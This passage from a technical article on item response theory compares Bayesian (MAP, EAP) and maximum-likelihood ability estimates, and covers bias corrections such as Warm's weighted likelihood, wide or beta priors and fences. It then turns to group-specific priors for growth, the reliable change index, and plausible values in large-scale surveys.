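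Later simulations show bias in the same direction. In *Simplicity Above Elegance*, the average MAP and EAP estimates approached the true ability much more slowly than the MLE as the test grew longer, especially for examinees away from the prior mean. *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing* found that, in adaptive tests that measure several abilities together, standard Bayesian scoring still substantially underestimated high abilities and overestimated low ones after 60 items. *On the Consistency of Bayesian Adaptive Testing under the Rasch Model* (2024) provides theoretical support for Bayesian adaptive tests when all items discriminate equally. But consistency describes what happens as the number of items grows indefinitely, and it does not guarantee a small bias after 30 or 60 items.

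### How an estimate can be less biased and less accurate

Wang and Vispoel (1998), in *Properties of Ability Estimation Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared maximum likelihood with three Bayesian methods (EAP, MAP and Owen's method) in simulated adaptive tests. Owen's method updates the estimate after every answer as if the posterior were normal. Bock and Mislevy had criticised this assumption as plainly false and pointed out that it makes the final score depend on the order of the items.

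The MLE had lower bias than the Bayesian methods but larger standard errors and root mean square error. Among the Bayesian methods, EAP gave the best overall results and Owen's method the worst. Wang and Wang, in *Precision of Warm's Weighted Likelihood Estimates for a Polytomous Model*, found the same tradeoff between bias and standard error on items that award partial credit, although the differences in root mean square error were not statistically significant.

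These results are compatible because the mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Shrinkage increases bias and reduces the standard error. Suppose the test information is 9 at every ability and the prior is standard normal. The MLE then has almost no bias and a standard error of 1/√9, or 0.333. The Bayesian estimate gives the answers a weight of 0.9, which cuts the standard error to 0.300 but introduces a bias of −0.1θ. The typical errors below are root mean squares.

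| True ability | MLE: typical error | Bayesian: bias | Bayesian: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.0 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.1 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.333 | −0.2 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.333 | −0.3 | 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.333 | −0.4 | 0.500 |
| Average over a standard normal population | 0.333 | 0.0 | 0.316 |

The Bayesian estimate is more accurate on average because most examinees are near the middle, but at ability 4 its typical error is 50% larger than the MLE's.

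Wang and Vispoel also found that the posterior standard deviation accurately estimated the actual standard error, whereas the usual formula for the MLE understated it. This favours the Bayesian methods, but a standard error measures only scatter, not bias. In the table's example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.316 for everyone. For the examinee at 4, this is slightly above the true scatter of 0.300 but well below the typical error of 0.500.

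The MLE tests were also less efficient. *Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) notes that an adaptive test's efficiency and precision depend heavily on its estimator and stopping rule. One reason for the difference here may be that a stopping rule based on the posterior standard deviation counts the prior as evidence. Stopping at 0.3 requires a total precision of 1/0.3², or 11.1, and a standard normal prior supplies 1 of this before the first question. An MLE test with the same limit must get all 11.1 from the items, so it needs about a tenth more items. For an examinee far above the calibration population, the prior is misleading evidence, and the test stops early partly because the rule counts it.

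When Wang and Vispoel sorted examinees into three broad ability groups before testing and started each group's test at a different point, the bias of the Bayesian methods fell sharply, while the maximum likelihood results hardly changed. A better starting point gives examinees better-matched items early in the test. If the prior mean moves with the starting point, as it naturally does in Owen's method, the estimate is also pulled towards a value closer to the examinee's true ability. Yang and colleagues similarly found that moderately accurate starting values made Bayesian estimators slightly better than maximum likelihood at classifying examinees.

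### What averages over a matched population hide

Simulation studies often draw their examinees from the same distribution that the scorer uses as a prior. The average bias over such a group can be zero even when nearly everyone's estimate is biased, because scores that are too low at the top cancel scores that are too high at the bottom. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT*, a guide to one simulation program, gives the formula for this overall average and calls it a "good-to-know" summary statistic, but this average cannot reveal shrinkage in a symmetric population.

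Examinees at the top are too rare to affect the average squared error much, even though squared errors don't cancel. In the example with an information of 9, examinees above ability 3 account for about 0.3% of the total squared error of the Bayesian estimates. A sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of them and almost certainly nobody above 4. Reporting the top fifth separately hardly helps, because it begins at ability 0.84 and the typical Bayesian error within it is 0.334, practically the same as for the MLE. In an adaptive test that Choi simulated with a bounded ability scale, EAP was more accurate than the MLE in the top fifth, with an error of 0.051 against 0.058.

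Rank correlation, another common measure of accuracy, does not detect shrinkage when the estimates keep the same order. Choi compared conditions with different priors and scoring-grid ranges, and the rank correlations between estimated and true ability were repeatedly the same across conditions to four decimal places.

If the examinees in the table's example came from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer kept the old prior, the Bayesian estimates would be too low by 0.3 on average. Their typical error would rise to 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the MLE. This calculation still assumes that the items are equally informative at every ability, which is seldom true of a test written for a weaker group.

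### A population three units above the calibration sample

Choi ran a simulation without that assumption, generating answers from a 2PL model for 1,500 examinees on 25 items and repeating each condition 20 times. The population mean was 0 in one condition, as in the calibration sample, and 3 in another. In a related simulation, 24.7% of examinees answered every item correctly when the mean was 3, compared with 0.2% when it was 0.

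Perfect scores give an infinite MLE, and the two models that Choi compared place ability on different scales. Choi therefore measured errors in the domain score, which is the proportion of the whole item bank that an examinee would be expected to answer correctly:

domain score = average of P(θ) over all items in the bank

An ordinary IRT model with a standard normal prior and Choi's Cognitive Trait Model each predicted this score by averaging it over the examinee's posterior distribution. In Choi's model, ability runs from 0, where an examinee fails every task in a domain, to 1, where the examinee succeeds at all of them. A third prediction was the proportion of answers the examinee got right.

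| Condition | IRT with normal prior | Bounded model | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 items, population mean 0 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 12 easy items only | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.238 |
| All 25 items, population mean 3 | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.054 |

Compared with the plain proportion, the prior reduced the error by about a tenth for the matched population, but the IRT error was 74% larger for the stronger population.

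On the full bank, the plain proportion estimates the domain score without systematic error, because the examinee has answered every item the score covers. Its only error comes from chance, which matters less near the ceiling. An item that the examinee passes half the time contributes a variance of 0.25, while one passed 95% of the time contributes less than 0.05. The error of the plain proportion therefore fell from 0.083 to 0.054 as the population became stronger.

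When all items have the same discrimination, the domain score predicted from the maximum likelihood estimate equals the plain proportion, even for a perfect score. The results for the plain proportion therefore also show how maximum likelihood would have performed.

Choi does not print the item parameters for these conditions, but a simpler test shows how the loss arises. Suppose that 25 items all have discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. An examinee at ability 3 should get 23.8 of them right, for a domain score of 0.953. With the standard normal prior, the MAP condition is

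23.8 − 25 × P(θ) = θ

which gives an estimate of 1.94. At that ability the expected number right is 21.9, for a domain score of 0.875. The prior has cancelled 1.9 right answers and lowered the predicted score by 0.078. The plain proportion would be off by about 0.042 from luck alone.

A domain score can make a large ability error look small. In the same example, the shortfall of 0.078 corresponds to a loss of more than one unit of ability, because the item curves are nearly flat at that level. Choi's errors of 0.094 and 0.054 therefore measure only how well each method predicts performance on this bank, not on harder items, where a unit of ability could make a large difference.

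### Why the plain proportion failed on the easy items

When examinees answered only 12 easy items, the plain proportion had an error of 0.238, more than twice that of either model. Chance alone cannot explain this, because the standard error of a proportion over 12 items is at most √(0.25/12), or 0.144. There must also have been a systematic error of at least 0.19, which arose because examinees do better on easy items than on the whole bank.

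Suppose half the items in a bank have difficulty −1.5 and half have difficulty 1.5, all with discrimination 1. An examinee at ability 0 passes 82% of the easy half, 18% of the hard half and 50% of the whole bank. Someone who sees only the easy half and reports 82% as the score on the full bank is wrong by 32 points, and adding more easy items would not reduce the error. An IRT model uses the known difficulties to convert 82% on the easy items into an ability of 0, and that ability into 50% on the full bank. Shrinkage adds some error, but far less than ignoring the difficulties does.

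Choi concludes that a model of ability is worth its complexity when examinees receive different items, but not when a uniformly strong group takes the same fixed test. The conversion requires item parameters that hold for the new examinees. The simulation guaranteed this by drawing every answer from a 2PL model.

### Information that the answers do not contain

Part of the difficulty at the top would remain under any prior, because examinees who answer every item correctly have identical data, and changing the prior or the scale cannot separate them by their answers. In the related simulation, Choi kept the items fixed and raised the population mean from 0 to 2 and then to 3. The number of distinct IRT estimates among the top fifth of examinees fell from 369 to 113 to about 43. Within that fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.545 to 0.375 to 0.276. The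 bounded model performed almost identically, with a correlation of 0.281 at a mean of 3.

The score reported for such examinees then depends heavily on the method. Choi rescored an old set of responses from 1,000 people to five questions of the Law School Admission Test, the entrance examination for American law schools. For the 298 people who had answered all five correctly, the EAP estimate was 0.67, the MAP estimate 0.75 and the MLE 1.00 on the scale from 0 to 1.

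### How far a bounded prior limits the pull

In the displaced population, the bounded model's error was 27% smaller than that of IRT with a normal prior. Choi attributes this to how far each prior can pull an estimate. A normal prior has no limit. Choi's bounded model uses a prior with density 6θ(1 − θ), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so it can pull an estimate no further than the middle of the interval. Near the top of the interval, the chances of success are also close to 1, so an error in ability changes the domain score very little.

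The bound alone does not make the pull small, since half of the interval is the entire distance from the middle of the scale to full mastery. The shape of the prior near the top matters more, and a change of scale makes this visible. Choi proves that when all items share the same slope, the bounded model is an ordinary logistic model with a relabelled ability scale. Near the top of the bounded scale, 1 − θ shrinks in proportion to exp(−h), where h is the equivalent logistic ability for items with discrimination 1. The prior density is proportional to 1 − θ there, and the change of scale multiplies it by another factor of 1 − θ. On the logistic scale, the density therefore falls off as

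exp(−2h)

This tail is exponential, like that of the double exponential prior in the previous section. The slope of its logarithm approaches −2, so the prior never cancels more than about two right answers, however strong the examinee. The standard normal prior cancelled 3.2 for the examinee at 4 on 30 items. When the item slopes are equal, a scorer could therefore get the same protection on an ordinary IRT scale by using a prior with the same tail. When the item slopes differ, the two models are not equivalent and the comparison is only approximate.

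The result for the displaced population does not show that the bounded model measures ability better in general, and Choi does not claim that it does. In the other two conditions, IRT was slightly more accurate in all 20 repetitions, though it had a small built-in advantage because a 2PL model generated the answers. When Choi instead generated answers from the bounded model, for a population that matched the prior, the errors were 0.0733 for the bounded model and 0.0734 for IRT.

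Choi also looked for an advantage of the bounded model in three tests and found none. One was the ranking of strong examinees described above. Another simulated 1,500 learners over four occasions, with fixed item parameters. The models ranked the learners about equally well at the end (0.831 for the bounded model and 0.830 for IRT), and IRT recovered individual gains slightly better (0.855 against 0.850).

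The remaining test examined the effect of recalibrating the items on a stronger population. Choi placed the same 200 examinees, with unchanged abilities, in populations whose means rose from 0 to 3, and recalibrated the items each time. The examinees' estimates moved by 71% of the spread of scores under IRT and by 69% under the bounded model. Recalibration fits the prior to the new population, but it also moves the scale, as happens whenever groups are calibrated separately. Choi advises holding the item parameters fixed whenever scores from different groups must be compared.

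Even a bounded prior still pulls on the estimates when the parameters are fixed. In another of Choi's simulations, 1,200 learners improved over six occasions, answering five items on each, and the scorer applied the same bounded prior afresh every time. The learners' true average gain was 0.551 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the estimated gain was 0.407, about a quarter too small. In a separate run with 600 learners, the typical error rose from 0.116 on the first occasion to 0.144 on the last, as the group moved away from the prior. By then, the posterior standard deviation that the scorer would have reported was 81% of the actual error.

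## Wider priors, weighted likelihood and other corrections

A scorer who knows nothing about a particular examinee can still weaken the prior or drop it. The simplest change is to keep the normal prior but give it a larger standard deviation σ. This moves the weight on the answers, w = σ²I/(1 + σ²I), towards 1. With a prior mean of 0, the bias, −(1 − w)θ, shrinks, but the standard error, w/√I, grows.

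The next table treats the information as equal at every ability. Its last column gives the typical error over a standard normal population.

| Test information | Prior σ | Bias at ability 4 | Standard error | Typical error over the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.300 | 0.316 |
| 9 | 2 | −0.11 | 0.324 | 0.325 |
| 9 | 4 | −0.03 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
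| 3 | 2 | −0.31 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.08 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

Raising σ from 1 to 4 removes over nine tenths of the bias in both cases. It makes scores for the population 5% less accurate on the more informative test and 13% less accurate on the other, where the prior had more influence on the scores.

A prior with σ = 4 implies that 45% of examinees lie more than 3 units from the average, compared with 0.3% in a standard normal population. Its purpose is to weaken the pull toward the average rather than to describe the examinees realistically.

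Widening the prior also leaves some bias. In the worked case, an examinee at ability 4 answers 30 items of discrimination 1 and difficulty 2. By Miyata and Yanagimoto's formula, at σ = 4 the MAP estimate is about 0.04 too high and the EAP estimate about 0.16 too high, because the upward bias of the likelihood now outweighs the prior's downward pull. EAP scoring with a wider prior also requires a wider grid of ability values.

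### How wide is wide enough?

*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (*Measurement*, 2022) singled out MAP priors with standard deviations of 4 and above. It used a simulation and data from an operational adaptive test for American schools, from kindergarten through grade 12. A vertical scale puts all these grades on one ability scale. The test followed the Rasch model, which is the 2PL with the same discrimination for every item.

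The study covered only how to score pupils who answer everything right or everything wrong. The score for a perfect test had to be finite and higher than both the MLE of pupils with one wrong answer and the difficulty of the items the pupil saw. Scores for all-wrong tests had to meet the same conditions in reverse. The wide MAP priors met these conditions, as did several methods based on maximum likelihood and the assignment of a constant.

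A short calculation shows why a narrow prior fails. Suppose all discriminations are 1, and let θ₁ be the MLE of an examinee with one wrong answer. At θ₁ the expected number of wrong answers is exactly 1, so the log-likelihood of a perfect score still rises there with slope 1. The prior pulls back with slope (θ₁ − μ)/σ². On the same items, the MAP estimate for a perfect score therefore exceeds θ₁ only if

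σ² > θ₁ − μ

On the 30 items of difficulty 2, θ₁ is 5.37, so σ must exceed 2.32. A perfect score gets a MAP estimate of 3.90 with σ = 1, 5.11 with σ = 2 and 6.32 with σ = 4. With a standard normal prior, the condition fails whenever θ₁ is more than one unit above the prior mean. On a scale that covers thirteen school grades, it would fail constantly in the upper grades if every grade shared one prior.

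The result therefore concerns only whether the scores fall in a sensible order. It doesn't establish that σ = 4 gives strong pupils accurate scores, because the assigned constants passed too, and a constant contains no measurement. The value 4 also depends on the scale. Users of the Rasch model usually fix the unit by setting the discrimination to 1, so 4 units need not be 4 standard deviations of any group of pupils.

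Another approach is to keep the prior and correct the score afterwards. Magis, Béland and Raîche (2011), in *A test-length correction to the estimation of extreme proficiency levels*, described the bias of MAP at the extremes as severe and used a simulation to find a correction factor that depends only on the number of items. In further simulations under the Rasch model, the corrected estimates behaved like the MLE and performed better than ordinary MAP for very low and very high abilities. But the shortfall also depends on how hard the items are. For the examinee at ability 4, it ranged from 0.48 to 1.73 on the 30-item tests calculated earlier, so a single factor for 30-item tests cannot correct all of them.

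### Warm's weighted likelihood

Maximum likelihood has no prior to pull its estimates inward, but it has a smaller outward bias. Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, proposed an estimator that removes most of this bias. The correction starts from a formula for the bias that Frederic Lord published in 1983.

Let S(θ) be the slope of the log-likelihood, the sum of a(x − P(θ)) over the items, and let d be the error of the MLE. In the 2PL, S falls at the rate I as ability rises, and I itself changes at the rate

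J(θ) = sum of a³ × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ)) × (1 − 2P(θ))

The slope is zero at the MLE. Expanding it around the true ability gives

0 ≈ S(θ) − I × d − ½ × J × d²

Over repeated tests, S at the true ability averages zero and d² averages about 1/I. What remains is

average of d ≈ −J/(2I²)

When the items are easy for the examinee, P is above one half, J is negative, and the MLE is too high on average. Near the top of the scale, a lucky right answer raises the estimate by more than an unlucky wrong answer lowers it. In the worked case, the formula gives a bias of +0.12.

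Adding a small term c to S shifts the solution by about c/I, so cancelling the bias takes c = J/(2I). The weighted likelihood estimate (WLE) is the θ that solves

sum over items of a(x − P(θ)) + J(θ)/(2I(θ)) = 0

Warm proved that the WLE is less biased than the MLE and has the same variance on long tests. The WLE removes the part of the bias that is inversely proportional to the number of items. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) explains, for a general method that David Firth published in 1993, that the remaining bias is inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data. Doubling the number of items thus halves the bias of the MLE and cuts that of the WLE to about a quarter.

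Because J is the rate of change of I, the added term is the slope of the logarithm of √I. The WLE therefore maximises √I(θ) × L(θ), which has the same form as a MAP estimate with √I(θ), known as the Jeffreys prior, as its prior. This prior depends only on the items, not on the calibration population.

The direction of the pull therefore differs. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that in logistic models the penalty pulls estimates towards the point where every outcome has an even chance, which on a test means towards the difficulty of the items. In the worked case, the Jeffreys term J/(2I) is −0.38 at the true ability, where the standard normal prior contributes −4. On 30 items of difficulty 6, the Jeffreys term for the same examinee is +0.38 and raises the score slightly, while the normal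 prior still lowers it.

### Half a right answer and half a wrong one

*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes an equivalent way to get Firth's estimates, which is to run maximum likelihood on slightly altered data. Applied to an ability test, the method gives each item a fraction of an extra answer, half of it right and half wrong. The fraction is the item's share of the test information. These shares add up to 1, so the WLE treats every examinee as having given exactly one more answer, half right. If all items have discrimination 1 and the same difficulty b, the result is

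WLE = b + ln((number right + ½) / (number wrong + ½))

In the worked case, the WLE for 26 right out of 30 is 3.77 and the MLE is 3.87. The WLE averages 4.00 over all the scores that an examinee at ability 4 might get. A perfect score gives a WLE of 6.11. Partchev also notes in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability* that the WLE stays finite for such patterns, and Kosmidis and Firth proved that this always holds.

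Their example is a basketball team, the Philadelphia 76ers, which had lost all 17 of its games that season by 3 December 2014. The maximum likelihood estimate of the team's strength was therefore minus infinity, but the software reported −19 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845 and no warning. Taken at face value, those numbers gave no evidence that the 76ers differed in strength from the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. The bias-reduced estimate was finite, with a usable standard error.

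The extra answer is made up, though, and contains no information about the examinee. Every perfect score on the 30 items gets an estimate of 6.11. The average WLE on this test is 4.93 at a true ability of 5, 5.57 at 6 and 6.03 at 8, so it rises by 0.64 between abilities 5 and 6 but only 0.46 between 6 and 8. The WLE levels off at a value set by the number and difficulty of the items, and only harder items could distinguish these examinees.

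The usual confidence intervals have a related flaw. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a test has finitely many possible results, each with a finite estimate and standard error, so these intervals must miss any true value that is extreme enough. For the 30 items, the highest 95% interval belongs to the perfect score and ends at about 8.95, so no interval covers an examinee whose ability is above that.

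Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated the exact average estimates for a Rasch test of 25 items with difficulties evenly spaced from −2.4 to 2.4. The bias of the MLE was below 0.1 for abilities within 2 units of the centre and peaked at 0.23, less than half the standard error, at an ability of 3.6. Warm's correction removed the bias for abilities between −4 and 4. In similar calculations for shorter tests, it worked with as few as 7 items. Linacre considered the bias of the MLE too small to matter for most practical purposes.

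The calculation replaced the infinite MLE for a perfect score with the estimate for 24.7 correct answers, and left that value uncorrected. About 35% of examinees at ability 4 would get a perfect score on this test, so the averages near the top depend partly on the substitute value.

In Warm's own simulations of fixed and adaptive tests, the WLE did better than both maximum likelihood and MAP on several criteria over a wide range of abilities. He treated the item parameters as known, however, and corrections of this kind do not fix errors in the item curves.

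*Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* tested another weighting of the likelihood, which gives items unequal weights, on simulated tests that mixed right-or-wrong items with partial-credit items. This method had considerably smaller errors than MLE, MAP and WLE at extreme abilities and slightly larger errors for abilities between −2 and 2. The WLE's typical error was very close to the MLE's, as expected, because the WLE removes a small bias and leaves the variance nearly unchanged. EAP was more accurate than all the likelihood methods in the middle of the range.

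### Nearly flat priors with hard limits

A different family of corrections keeps a prior but makes it almost flat. The beta distribution lives on a bounded interval, and with suitable settings its density changes little across most of that interval and drops to zero at the ends. One example on the range from −6 to 6 is

f(θ) proportional to √((6 + θ)(6 − θ))

The logarithm of this density has slope −θ/(36 − θ²). On items with discrimination 1, the prior's pull is equivalent to removing 0.03 of a right answer at ability 1 and 0.2 at ability 4, compared with 1 and 4 right answers under the standard normal prior. The pull grows without bound as ability approaches the limit of 6, so every estimate stays inside the interval.

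The small pull that remains is useful because it offsets part of the upward bias of maximum likelihood. The WLE's correction in the worked case was −0.38, so a prior term of −0.2 offsets about half of that bias. This offset can make a Bayesian estimate nearly unbiased over a wide range. The balance depends on the chosen interval and shape, and the estimate for an examinee at 7 could not reach the true value.

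Wang, Hanson and Lau (1999), in *Reducing Bias in CAT Trait Estimation*, applied a beta prior to MAP and called the result essentially unbiased MAP. They compared its bias, standard error and root mean square error with those of the corresponding version of EAP, ordinary MAP under a standard normal prior, the WLE and the MLE, varying the shape of the prior, the item bank and the practical constraints on the test. The new method performed best overall. In fixed-length tests it had significantly less bias but, as is usual when bias is reduced, a slightly higher root mean square error. It also did reasonably well when tests stopped at a fixed posterior variance.

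### Maximum likelihood with fences

Han proposed a more mechanical device in 2016. The scorer adds two imaginary items to every test, one very easy and one very hard, and marks the easy one right and the hard one wrong. Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk (2019), in *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST*, describe typical settings, with difficulties of −3.5 and 3.5 and a discrimination of 3. The estimate maximises

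P(lower fence right) × (1 − P(upper fence right)) × L(θ)

Because the fences have high discrimination, they have little effect on estimates well inside them. In the worked case, the upper fence cancels 0.03 of a right answer at ability 2, 1.5 right answers at ability 3.5 and 2.5 at ability 4. Someone in the middle of the scale therefore gets practically the MLE, while someone with a perfect score gets a finite estimate just beyond the fence, which is 4.29 in this case.

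Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk simulated tests that adapt in blocks of items called modules. Every examinee took the same opening module and then one of three modules chosen to suit the result, and in half the conditions a third stage followed. The items were 159 eighth-grade mathematics questions from the 2015 round of TIMSS, an international school assessment. Each run had 5,000 simulated examinees, drawn either from a standard normal distribution or evenly from −3 to 3. Four of the sixteen combinations gave these root mean square errors:

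| Population | Stages | Items per module | MLE | EAP | MLE with fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 5 | 4.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Normal | 3 | 20 | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Uniform | 2 | 5 | 6.02 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Uniform | 3 | 20 | 2.52 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The paper attributes the enormous errors of plain maximum likelihood to its need for at least one right and one wrong answer. EAP had a clear advantage over fences when examinees clustered around the average, but the advantage almost disappeared when they did not. The error with fences was 27% to 48% larger than with EAP in the normal population, and 2% to 4% larger in the uniform population, which has many more people near the extremes.

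Fences also produced less bias than EAP at the extremes, and almost no bias at any ability level in the uniform population. According to the paper's abstract, plain MLE is less biased than EAP at extreme abilities, but the paper's results show the opposite.

All the examinees in the uniform population, and all but two or three in a typical normal one, had true abilities between the fences, so the simulation doesn't test the method on people beyond them. R Documentation's *mlef*, the manual page for one implementation of the method, gives default fences at −5 and 5 with a discrimination of 5. Using these defaults in the worked case changes the average estimate from 3.58 to 4.02. The rule that a fence must lie outside every real item sets only a minimum distance, so if a bank has few hard items, the upper fence can be well below the abilities of the strongest examinees.

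### One outlier or a whole population

The table below compares the corrections on the same 30 items of difficulty 2, including the effect of chance. The items are equally informative at abilities 0 and 4, so the two columns of typical errors are comparable. The beta prior is the example above.

| Estimator | Average estimate at ability 4 | Typical error at ability 4 | Average estimate at ability 6 | Typical error at ability 0 |
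|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, normal prior, σ = 1 | 3.25 | 0.81 | 3.79 | 0.44 |
| MAP, normal prior, σ = 2 | 3.80 | 0.50 | 4.84 | 0.60 |
| MAP, normal prior, σ = 4 | 4.05 | 0.63 | 5.73 | 0.73 |
| MAP, beta prior from −6 to 6 | 4.03 | 0.55 | 5.21 | 0.77 |
| WLE | 4.00 | 0.59 | 5.57 | 0.59 |
| MLE with fences at ±3.5 | 3.58 | 0.51 | 4.16 | 0.72 |
| MLE with fences at ±5 | 4.02 | 0.46 | 4.76 | 0.86 |

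Every correction is more accurate than the standard normal prior for the examinee at ability 4 and less accurate for the examinee at 0. The wide fences have the smallest error at 4, but only because of where they happen to be placed. They keep all estimates below about 4.9, which limits how far an examinee at 4 can be overestimated but causes an examinee at 6 to be badly underestimated. A normal prior with σ = 2 also has a smaller error than the WLE at 4, despite its bias, because its estimates vary less. At 6, both the fences and this prior are less accurate than the WLE.

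If a tester expects some examinees to have ability 4 and the rest ability 0, the WLE has a smaller mean squared error than the estimate under a standard normal prior only when more than about a third of the examinees are at 4. A typical school year group has far fewer than that, but a laboratory that tests only its newest models may have well over a third. Priors that use an examinee's group or history are an attempt to suit both settings.

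In practice, the choice of estimator depends on its purpose. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* reports that test developers often prefer maximum likelihood because an informative prior biases the scores, and that many adaptive tests use EAP for the first few items and switch to maximum likelihood for the final score. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* uses EAP in its simulations despite its larger bias because its mean squared error is smaller.

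Ability estimates are sometimes used to calibrate new items. In *Item Parameter Estimation of the 2PL IRT Model With Fixed Ability Estimates*, Fu, Ho and Tan compared several ability estimators for this purpose, treating the estimates as known. They recommend MAP, with the WLE as second choice. One likely reason is that unshrunk estimates spread out more than the true abilities, which makes new items appear to discriminate less sharply than they do. The simulated examinees came from a standard normal population, 1,000 at a time, so the prior was correct for the group as a whole. A tester could reasonably calibrate items with MAP scores and still report the WLE to an examinee far above everyone else.

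## Priors that use an examinee's group, date or earlier results

A prior that suits a population as a whole can still make the estimated difference between two groups within it too small. Under Kelley's formula, if a test has a reliability of 0.8, each examinee's estimate is 0.8 times the observed score plus 0.2 times the prior mean. If two groups share a prior, the prior's contribution is the same for everyone and cancels when a researcher compares the groups' averages, so a true difference of 1.0 comes out as 0.8. The same happens when one group takes the test at two dates and gains 1.0 in between. Testing more people reduces the random error in the averages but does not remove the shrinkage.

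Fitting the common prior to both groups together helps only a little. Suppose two equally large groups have average abilities of −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 1, and the test's error variance is 0.25. The combined population has mean 0 and variance 1.25, so a prior fitted to it gives the answers a weight of 1.25/1.5, or 0.83. The estimates still understate the difference between the groups by a sixth, even though the prior has the right mean and variance for the combined population. This is because a common prior gives the same estimate to all examinees with the same observed score, although those from the stronger group are more able on average.

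*Evaluations of the sum-score-based and item response theory-based tests*, a simulation study of methods for comparing group averages, calculates EAP scores this way, using one standard normal prior and the reference group's item parameters for both groups.

### Growth and treatment effects

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a programme without a randomised trial by subtracting an untreated group's change from a treated group's change. If treated pupils gain 0.7 and the others 0.2, the effect is 0.5, but estimating it from scores with a reliability of 0.8 and a common prior gives 0.4. *Item Response Theory Models for Difference-in-Difference Estimates* (2023) notes that test vendors frequently use a scoring model that treats both groups as one population. The study compared this practice with IRT models that included the research design's groups and dates. These models reduced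 bias and made real effects easier to detect, but they could also produce more false positives.

Kuhfeld and Soland (2020), in *Avoiding bias from sum scores in growth estimates*, studied a single cohort that answered the same kind of survey repeatedly. They recovered growth best with IRT models that treat the trait at each date as a separate but correlated quantity. These models can give each date its own mean, and they use a person's answers at one date to help estimate the trait at the others.

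Clinicians face the same problem with individual patients. The reliable change index compares a patient's scores before and after treatment:

index = (score after − score before) / √(SE² before + SE² after)

A large value means that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the change. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, point out that earlier researchers used the same standard normal prior before and after treatment, which in effect assumes that treatment changes nothing on average. They propose estimating the group's mean and variance after treatment and using them in the prior for the second score.

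The arithmetic is simple when the answers have a weight of 0.8 at both dates:

estimated gain = 0.8 × true gain + 0.2 × gain built into the priors

Here a gain means an improvement in the patient's condition.

| Gain built into the priors | True gain 0 | True gain 0.5 | True gain 1.0 | True loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.96 | −0.64 |

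Chalmers and Campbell simulated tests of 5, 10 and 20 items with five answer categories each, and true improvements of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They used priors with built-in gains of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. As in the table, bias was smallest when the built-in gain was close to the true one, and a prior with a built-in gain produced a small false gain in patients who had not changed. Even for those patients, the typical error was smaller than with Warm's WLE. On the five-item test, the power to detect a real change was sometimes more than 10% higher with the 0.8 prior than with the WLE. The false-positive rate stayed slightly below its nominal 10%.

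The main danger, shown in the last column of the table, is that a patient who gets worse while the group improves will appear to have deteriorated less than they did. In an extreme case, the prior could hide the deterioration. Chalmers and Campbell therefore suggest also calculating the change without an informative prior for anyone who seems to differ from the group. They recommend the WLE until enough patients have taken the second test to show how the group has changed.

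### Latent regression and plausible values

Large education surveys need accurate group averages but do not have to report a score for any pupil. Two examples are the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in the United States and the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across countries. Each pupil answers only part of the item pool, so the answers leave considerable uncertainty about that pupil's ability. Analysts deal with this through a latent regression, which predicts ability from background variables:

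θ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

The x's are variables that describe the pupil, such as country, sex or parents' education. The term ε is the part of ability that these variables do not predict, and it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². If the only variable is 0 for one group and 1 for another, β₀ is the first group's mean ability and β₁ is the second group's mean minus the first's.

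Nobody observes θ, so the software looks for the coefficients and the σ² that make all the pupils' answers most probable:

product over pupils of ∫ L(θ) f(θ | x) dθ

L(θ) is the likelihood of one pupil's answers, and f(θ | x) is the normal distribution that the regression gives for pupils with background variables x. This step estimates the group difference directly from the answers without calculating individual scores, so shrinkage in those scores can't distort the comparison.

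To let other researchers analyse the data without fitting this model, the survey combines each pupil's answers with the prior from the regression and draws several abilities at random from the resulting posterior. These draws are called plausible values. A researcher calculates the statistic of interest once with each set of draws and averages the results. The variation between the results shows how much uncertainty the imprecise measurement adds.

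An example with two groups shows why random draws can be better than best estimates. The groups' average abilities differ by 1, the standard deviation within each group is 1, and the error variance is 0.25. The common prior in the table is standard normal.

| Scores | Difference between groups | Standard deviation within groups | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
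| EAP, common prior | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| EAP, each group's own prior | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Plausible values, common prior | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Plausible values, each group's own prior | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

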